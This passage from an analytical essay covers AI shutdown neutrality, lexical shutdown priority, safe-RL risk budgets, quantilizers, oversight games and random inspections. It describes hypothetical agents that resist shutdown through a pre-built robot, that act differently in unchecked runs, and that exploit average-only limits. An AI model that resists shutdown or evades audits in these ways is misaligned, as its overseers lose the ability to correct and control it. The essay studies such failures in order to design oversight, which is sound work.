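An ex ante designer would have the agent delay shutdown one time in three, and an ex post designer would never have it delay. The ex ante odds depend on the utilities, but DReST trains the agent to delay half the time regardless. The coin toss is meant to give the agent a lack of preference, not to strike a compromise between the two objectives. If Thornley is right, that lack of preference will make the agent accept shutdown later.

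Neutrality, as measured in the experiments, is also a property of the agent's choice probabilities rather than of any single run. A neutral agent delays shutdown in about half its runs, so someone who watches one delayed run can't tell it from an agent that always delays. Even five delays in a row would happen about 3 per cent of the time with a neutral agent. An overseer who judges each run separately and penalises every delay would train the neutrality away.

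Neutrality+ is more closely connected to ex ante aggregation. It treats each possible run length as if it were a principal certain that the run will last that long. Neutrality is then a form of ex ante Pareto, because an option is preferred if it is at least as good for every length and better for one. Like Harsanyi, Thornley combines a condition of this kind with a form of independence and derives a sum whose weights the conditions do not determine. Once training has fixed the rate of exchange between lengths, each length counts equally, however improbable it is.

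The sum over lengths has no ex post version, unlike a plain sum over real principals. A finished run has only one length, so the other "principals" have no utility in that outcome. Averaging over outcomes would bring back the probabilities that Neutrality+ leaves out.

Thornley's argument for choosing at random between a short run and a long one doesn't depend on fairness. Neither run has a claim to take place, so Diamond's argument for tossing a coin between two patients doesn't support tossing one between two lengths, and Harsanyi's reply to Diamond isn't an objection to doing so. The exact odds also matter much less than in a fair lottery. Thornley's argument works as long as the agent's choice of length is genuinely random, so odds of 70 to 30 would be enough.

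### Whether the agent keeps to its choice

An agent that tosses a coin for the computing hour may want to toss again. The gridworld agent has less opportunity to do this, because the run is longer once it steps on the button. A real task might offer many chances to delay shutdown. If an agent has five chances and tosses a fair coin at each, it will decline all of them in only one run out of 32 on average. It therefore almost always gets a longer run, even though it never prefers one. To make short and long runs equally likely, it would have to delay with a probability of about 13 per cent each time. DReST rewards this pattern in training, but an agent that met more chances in use than it had in training would delay too often.

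Repeated random choices can also leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose it trades a short run worth 2 for a long run worth 4, and later trades that for a short run worth 1. It had no preference between the two options in either trade, but it prefers the run it started with to the one it ended with. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, provided it remembers the options it gave up. DReST requires it to forget only earlier runs, so it can keep this record within a run.

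A deployed agent isn't supposed to toss coins, but it can still change its mind when it gets news. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents have a reason to manage the news, as agents with utility indifference do. In one case, an agent will have earned $2 if shutdown comes early. If shutdown comes late, it will have earned $5 after good news or $2 after bad news, but good news also makes an early shutdown likely. The agent can build a robot now that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. More of the late shutdowns would then follow good news, which would raise their average from $2.50 to $3.33. Early shutdowns would still yield $2, so the agent builds the robot if it costs nothing.

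Without the robot, the agent lets people shut it down if the good news arrives, because resisting would then leave it worse off at either length. It wants to bind its later self to a plan that its later self would reject. Thornley expects binding arrangements to have large enough drawbacks to deter the agent. A resolute agent served both principals better in the computing case, but here a resolute agent would carry out its original plan and resist shutdown.

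The same averaging leads neutral agents to violate the independence axiom. The average for a given length depends on every case that ends at that length, so mixing two options with the same third option can reverse the agent's preference between them. Neutral agents violate the axiom because they judge each length separately, whatever its probability, rather than for the sake of fairness, as Diamond's followers do.

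### Putting shutdown first

An agent can also accept shutdown without any random choices if it always ranks obeying the shutdown instruction above the task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving the instruction *lexical priority*. The agent compares options first by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh obedience. After an instruction to shut down, a run that obeys and collects 2 coins beats one that disobeys and collects 4, or even 4 million. If the person says to carry on, obeying means staying on, so the agent can work normally.

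If such an agent compares options first by the probability of obedience and then by the expected task score, the order of aggregation makes no difference. The agent always prefers obeying to a coin toss between obeying and disobeying, because the toss halves the probability of obedience. It satisfies independence and has no reason to toss again. It violates continuity, which would require a large enough chance of success at the task to outweigh a small enough chance of disobedience.

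Giving up continuity can make the agent useless. The agent can nearly always make obedience slightly more likely, for instance by checking again that a shutdown instruction would reach it. If any such improvement outranks any amount of work, the agent will keep checking and never start the task. A designer could treat very small differences as ties, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept for the sake of the task, a decision the strict ranking was supposed to avoid.

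The ranking is also hard to teach. Benavoli and colleagues note that whether a person prefers shutdown depends on the instruction they have just given, and that an agent can't easily learn this from data on people's preferences. The agent must also recognise what counts as evading an instruction, which could range from disabling a script to talking its operator out of a decision. The length of a run is much easier to observe, and Thornley hopes this will make POST easier to instil reliably.

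A developer could use both approaches. Thornley recommends also training agents to dislike resisting shutdown. Even a weak and patchy aversion gives an agent another reason not to resist, and a neutral agent won't do something it dislikes just to run longer.

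## Random checks, random deferral and risk budgets in oversight

An overseer who can't watch everything an agent does can randomly allow a risky action on a small share of runs, or inspect a random sample of them. Some of these designs limit only the expected harm, so an agent can meet the limit and still do serious damage in a single run. Others limit the harm in every run.

### A budget for expected harm

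Engineers usually write safety limits into reinforcement learning as a *constrained Markov decision process*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard form. Besides its reward, the agent has one or more costs, each measuring some kind of harm or use of resources. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, subject to

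E[total cost i] ≤ d_i for every cost i,

where d_i is the limit for that cost.

Suppose a developer has a safe policy with reward 0 and cost 0, a risky one with reward 10 and cost 1, and a limit of 0.1 on average cost. Always running the risky policy breaks the limit. Running it one time in ten, and the safe one otherwise, gives an average reward of 1 and an average cost of 0.1, and no permitted policy earns more. If the limit applied to each run instead, the agent could never use the risky policy and would earn 0. One limit is enough to make a random policy best here, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect random policies with having several limits.

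Many algorithms replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of the limited quantity. In the example, the agent always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10 the two policies tie, so no penalty makes mixing them at one in ten the only best choice. The algorithms that Kushwaha and colleagues describe raise the penalty while the agent exceeds its budget and lower it while the agent stays under it. An agent trained this way could switch back and forth between the two policies and meet its budget only on average over time.

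A limit on expected cost is a form of ex ante aggregation, because it constrains only the average over chance outcomes. In the computing case without the outside cluster (J), let each principal's cost be 1 minus their utility. A cap of 0.5 on each principal's expected cost permits only the fair coin toss (F), because the shortened runs (S) give each principal a cost of 0.6. If the cap is instead 0.6 on each principal's cost in every run, only the shortened runs comply.

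### Limits that hold in every run

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common kinds of limit. The table applies each to the policy that takes the risk one time in ten. Every limit is 0.1, and the cost of 1 comes from a single visit to an unsafe state.

| What the limit applies to | What it covers | One risky run in ten |
|---|---|---|
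| Expected total cost | The lottery | Allowed |
| Expected number of visits to unsafe states | The lottery | Allowed |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | The lottery | Allowed |
| Expected cost at each step | The lottery | Allowed |
| Total cost of every run | Every run | Forbidden |
| Cost at each step of every run, with a fixed or a changing limit | Every run | Forbidden |

If a limit at each step applies to the expected cost, the agent may still do harm in a tenth of its runs. The limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state also applies to the lottery, but it counts repeated harm within a run only once. A policy that makes ten unsafe visits in one run out of a hundred, and none in the rest, has an expected 0.1 visits per run but only a 1 per cent chance of making any. The probability can never exceed the expected number, so a developer who finds the probability hard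 to work with can limit the expected number instead.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects to random policies because a self-driving car might change lanes at random, and to average limits because it might run out of fuel. Even limiting net fuel use on every journey may not be enough. A car with a 50-litre tank that needs 60 litres before it can take on another 20 has a net use of only 40, but it runs out before refuelling. An *anytime* constraint prevents this by keeping the running total within the budget at every moment of every run.

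Ruling out random choices can reduce what a developer earns and makes the best policy harder to compute. In the example with two policies, a developer who always runs the same one earns 0 instead of 1, even under the average limit. Computers can quickly find the best random policy under an expected-cost limit, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard for most common limits, so no known method solves every large case quickly. McMahan's algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in a reasonable time if there is only one limit, whether on expected cost, on every run or at any time. It can't handle a limit on the probability of harm.

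Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider safety "on average" unsuitable for a Mars rover, because a single violation may be catastrophic. Their agent estimates how unsafe each action is, with a margin of error, and takes only actions that would stay within the safety limits even at the top of that margin. If no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop before any violation and receives a penalty for the step that led there. In simulated tests it broke no limit, even during training. The guarantee covers every run if the margins are right, which is highly probable but not certain. The remaining risk is correlated across runs, because a margin that is wrong for some situation will be wrong every time the agent meets it.

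### Random draws from a trusted distribution

All these limits require someone to measure the cost. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design for harms that the designer may have failed to include in the agent's goal. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people doing the job usually do. It ranks these actions by its own utility function and picks at random from the top share, q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the guarantee. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

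Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q

When q is 0.1, the agent takes any given action at most ten times as often as people do, so it causes at most ten times as much expected harm as they do.

Suppose people choose equally often among 100 plans, one of which does 1 unit of hidden damage. Their expected damage is 0.01. If that plan scores highest on the agent's utility function, as a harmful shortcut might, a utility maximiser picks it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in ten, so its expected damage is 0.1, the most the bound allows. But when the quantilizer picks it, the damage is 1, the same as with the maximiser.

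The guarantee depends on the random choice. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behaviour tends to settle on one action. If people rarely take that action, it could be enormously harmful yet add little to the average harm from human behaviour. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

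Carey shows that the guarantee fails if the hidden effects can also be very good. Suppose one of the 100 plans does hidden damage of 100 and another has a hidden benefit of 100, so that people break even on average. A 0.1-quantilizer whose top ten plans include the first but not the second loses an average of 10. This loss can grow without limit if the hidden effects get larger but still cancel out for people, so only exact imitation of people offers a guarantee.

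Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agents' score was a poor substitute for the true goal. Ordinary optimisers gamed the score on all three, and quantilizers did better on the true goal. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizers did substantially better on only one task, a hopping robot, and only with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

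MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This may be because the factor of ten can multiply. If a harm requires a particular sequence of five actions, an agent that quantilizes separately at each step may produce that sequence up to 100,000 times as often as people do. Drawing one complete plan at the start keeps the factor at ten.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses a similar cap. It combines a safe policy, whose expected loss is within a chosen limit, with a second policy trained for reward. The combined policy starts with the second policy's action probabilities, caps each one at β times the safe policy's probability for that action, and then rescales them to add up to 1. A higher β brings the combined policy closer to the one trained for reward. The developer chooses the loss limit, and the method uses calibration data to set β. The limit applies to expected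 loss, so a single run can exceed it.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

An agent can also hand risky decisions to a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which an existing AI model proposes an action at each step. The agent either plays the action or asks, and at the same time the person either trusts or oversees. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, even if the person chose to oversee.

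Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent doesn't hurt the person by acting alone when it gains from doing so. The game must have a *potential*, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the potential rises. The person's expected payoff changes by the same amount as the potential, plus a part that depends only on the agent's policy. Overman and Bayati assume that this part doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so the person's expected payoff can't fall either. The person may still do worse in a particular run. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, but the result is then true by definition.

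A second, stronger theorem uses a shared reward that penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If some pairs of policies never lead to an unsafe action, then in the pair among them with the lowest expected oversight penalty, neither player can lower that penalty by changing policy alone without risking an unsafe action. Safety holds with probability 1, and only the oversight penalty is averaged over runs. The guarantee covers only actions that the designer has classified as unsafe.

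Neither player needs to randomise, because potential games have equilibria in which both act predictably. The agent asks for oversight only where there is danger, and otherwise acts on its own. Chance matters mainly in training, when the players try out different choices.

Overman and Bayati first tested this in a gridworld, after adding lava that the existing model had never encountered. The simulated overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The violation rate still fell from about 15 per cent to zero, while the share of steps with an intervention fell from about 50 to 28 per cent. The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a first trade with no amount. Language models served as both agent and overseer. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the overseer oversaw 99.8 per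 cent. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent.

If the misses were independent, about one risky step in 125 would go ahead without oversight. But an agent that asks 99 per cent of the time might always ask in 99 situations and never in the hundredth. A user who keeps meeting the hundredth situation would have no protection.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, extends the game to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the operator can't see, but it doesn't know how much she cares about accidents. Suppose she cares enough that a grab is worth 430 to her on a sound shelf and −840 on a bad one. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30 per cent, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would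 allow the grab if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even when it knows that the shelf is bad.

If both understand that the robot asks only about bad shelves, the operator will stop the grab whenever the robot asks. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that the operator cares about accidents is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. In Tong's example the robot puts that chance at 50 per cent, and the arrangement gains an average of 96 per proposal.

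Tong proves that this one-round problem also has a solution without random choices. The expected gain is convex in the probabilities of asking, so it is highest when each of them is 0 or 1. Random requests would also make the signal less useful. If the robot asked about every bad shelf and half of the sound ones, the chance of danger after a request would be 46 per cent. The operator would still stop the grab, but she would stop many safe ones too. If the robot asked about every shelf, she would learn nothing from its requests and would let every grab go ahead.

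Over several rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents. In the example, 90 per cent of grabs from a bad shelf end with a toppled stack or a dropped item, and neither happens with a sound shelf. Learning this way is acceptable only if people can repair the damage from the first accident.

### Random inspections

When the agent and the overseer share a reward, neither gains from being unpredictable. But an overseer who suspects the agent could gain by breaking a rule has a reason to check runs at random, because an agent that knows which runs the overseer will check can behave well in those and break the rule in the others.

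Suppose breaking the rule gains the agent G, and the overseer checks each run with probability p and imposes a penalty F for a violation. The agent does better to obey if

p × F > G

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20, the overseer has to check more than 5 per cent of runs. If a check detects only half of all violations, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

An agent that knows the odds and maximises its expected payoff will then obey in every run, including those nobody checks. But this guarantee depends on deterrence. If the agent breaks the rule by mistake, or doesn't care about the penalty, checking 5 per cent of runs misses 95 per cent of violations. For example, the threat of shutdown would not deter an agent trained to be neutral about being shut down.

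Random checks are much more likely to catch an agent that breaks a rule repeatedly than one that breaks it once. If the overseer checks 5 per cent of runs, an agent that breaks the rule in a single run has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, while one that breaks it in 100 runs has a 99 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

The overseer also has to keep to the announced odds. If the threat works, the checks find nothing, and since each check is costly, the overseer will be tempted to skip some of the selected ones. Once the agent expects this, the threat stops working. As with the coin toss for the computing hour, it helps to commit beforehand, for instance by having software start the selected inspections automatically. Without such a commitment, the only stable outcome may be for both sides to act at random. If a check costs 1 and prevents damage of 50 when there is a violation,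 the agent will break the rule about 2 per cent of the time, just often enough to make checking worth its cost.

### Verifying a policy that tosses coins

As with the agents that delay shutdown half the time, a single run doesn't reveal an agent's probabilities, but statistical tests over many runs can help. After 29 runs without a risky action, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the agent takes one in fewer than one run in ten. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs. Both results apply to the agent in use only if it behaves as it did in testing.

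A tester who can read the agent's code or run a copy doesn't have to estimate its probabilities by counting its actions. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between learning an agent's probabilities and learning which action it is about to draw. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, an opponent gains nothing from knowing those probabilities but can win every time by knowing the robot's next move.

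In the main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 to Bob. Without inspection, Bob does best to send a robot that defects, so Alice refuses. If she can pay a small fee to see the draw, both can do better than when she refuses.

If Alice can see only the probabilities, inspection doesn't help. A robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time is still worth lending to, so Bob has no reason to send one that always cooperates. He can go down to 83.3 per cent, where Alice expects only to break even on the loan. Inspecting the robot then gains her nothing to cover the fee, so she doesn't inspect, and without inspection she refuses the loan.

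A risk budget creates a similar incentive. If a regulator checks only that an agent's expected harm is within the limit, a company that profits from the risk will probably run the agent at the limit.

The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially, without the robot being able to detect it. Under partial trust, she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to him if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2 per cent of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he mostly sends a robot that cooperates exactly that often, which gives Alice an expected gain of about $5,900 before the inspection fee. He also sometimes sends a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes skips the inspection and trusts partially, but both still profit if the fee is low. By analogy, verifying an agent's odds is more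 useful to an overseer who can limit the agent's spending or permissions than to one who can only approve or ban it.

Another way to verify the odds is to use a random number that the agent doesn't generate. Suppose the agent publishes a rule that it will take the risk if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.1. The number then comes from a public source that neither the agent nor its overseer controls. If a log records the rule, the number and the action, anyone can check whether the agent followed the rule on each run, without having to estimate the odds statistically.

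For this to work, before the number appears, the agent has to log the rule and the decision it applies to. Otherwise, it could wait for a low number and then choose which decision to use it for. It must also accept the first number. For inspections, the number has to stay secret until the agent has acted. The overseer can publish the odds in advance, seal the draw and open it afterwards. The log doesn't show whether one in ten was an acceptable rate, or whether the risky action does as little harm as the developer believes.

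### Separate draws and shared draws

A public random number can create a new risk if many agents use it. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a one-in-ten chance of taking a risk that costs 1:

| | Expected total cost | Likely totals | Chance of a total above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 100 | About 70 to 130 | Practically zero |
| One shared draw | 100 | 0 or 1,000 | 10% |

Each copy meets its budget of 0.1 in both cases, because linking the draws doesn't change its expected cost. If the copies' owners can absorb at most 200 in total, only separate draws are safe. The developer can separate them by combining the public number with each copy's serial number and scrambling the result, which gives every copy its own draw that anyone can still check.

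Separate draws don't prevent the mistakes that copies of one model share. For example, quantilizers that start from the same trusted distribution have the same blind spots. If the risky action turns out to cause a loss of 100 instead of 1, about 100 of the 1,000 copies will still take it.

Limiting the average is reasonable when harms are numerous, small, independent and easy to repair. If 1,000 agents occasionally misfile a document, their owner can predict the total fairly well and pay someone to correct the errors. When the harms fall on different people, each person may need a separate limit. Otherwise, an agent that always puts the same tenth of its users at risk would meet the same overall budget as one that spreads the risk evenly.

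The average is a poor guide to irreversible harms. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the only copy of an archive, the chance of losing it within 100 runs is 63 per cent. The limit should therefore apply to the whole period of use. Keeping the total risk over 100 runs to 1 per cent allows only about 0.01 per cent per run. If even that is too much, the developer has to forbid the action in every run or make the agent ask first. Asking is also easier to justify when the stakes are high. If a bad grab in Tong's warehouse cost 84,000 instead of 840, asking would be worthwhile even if the chance that the operator would stop it were only about one in 800.
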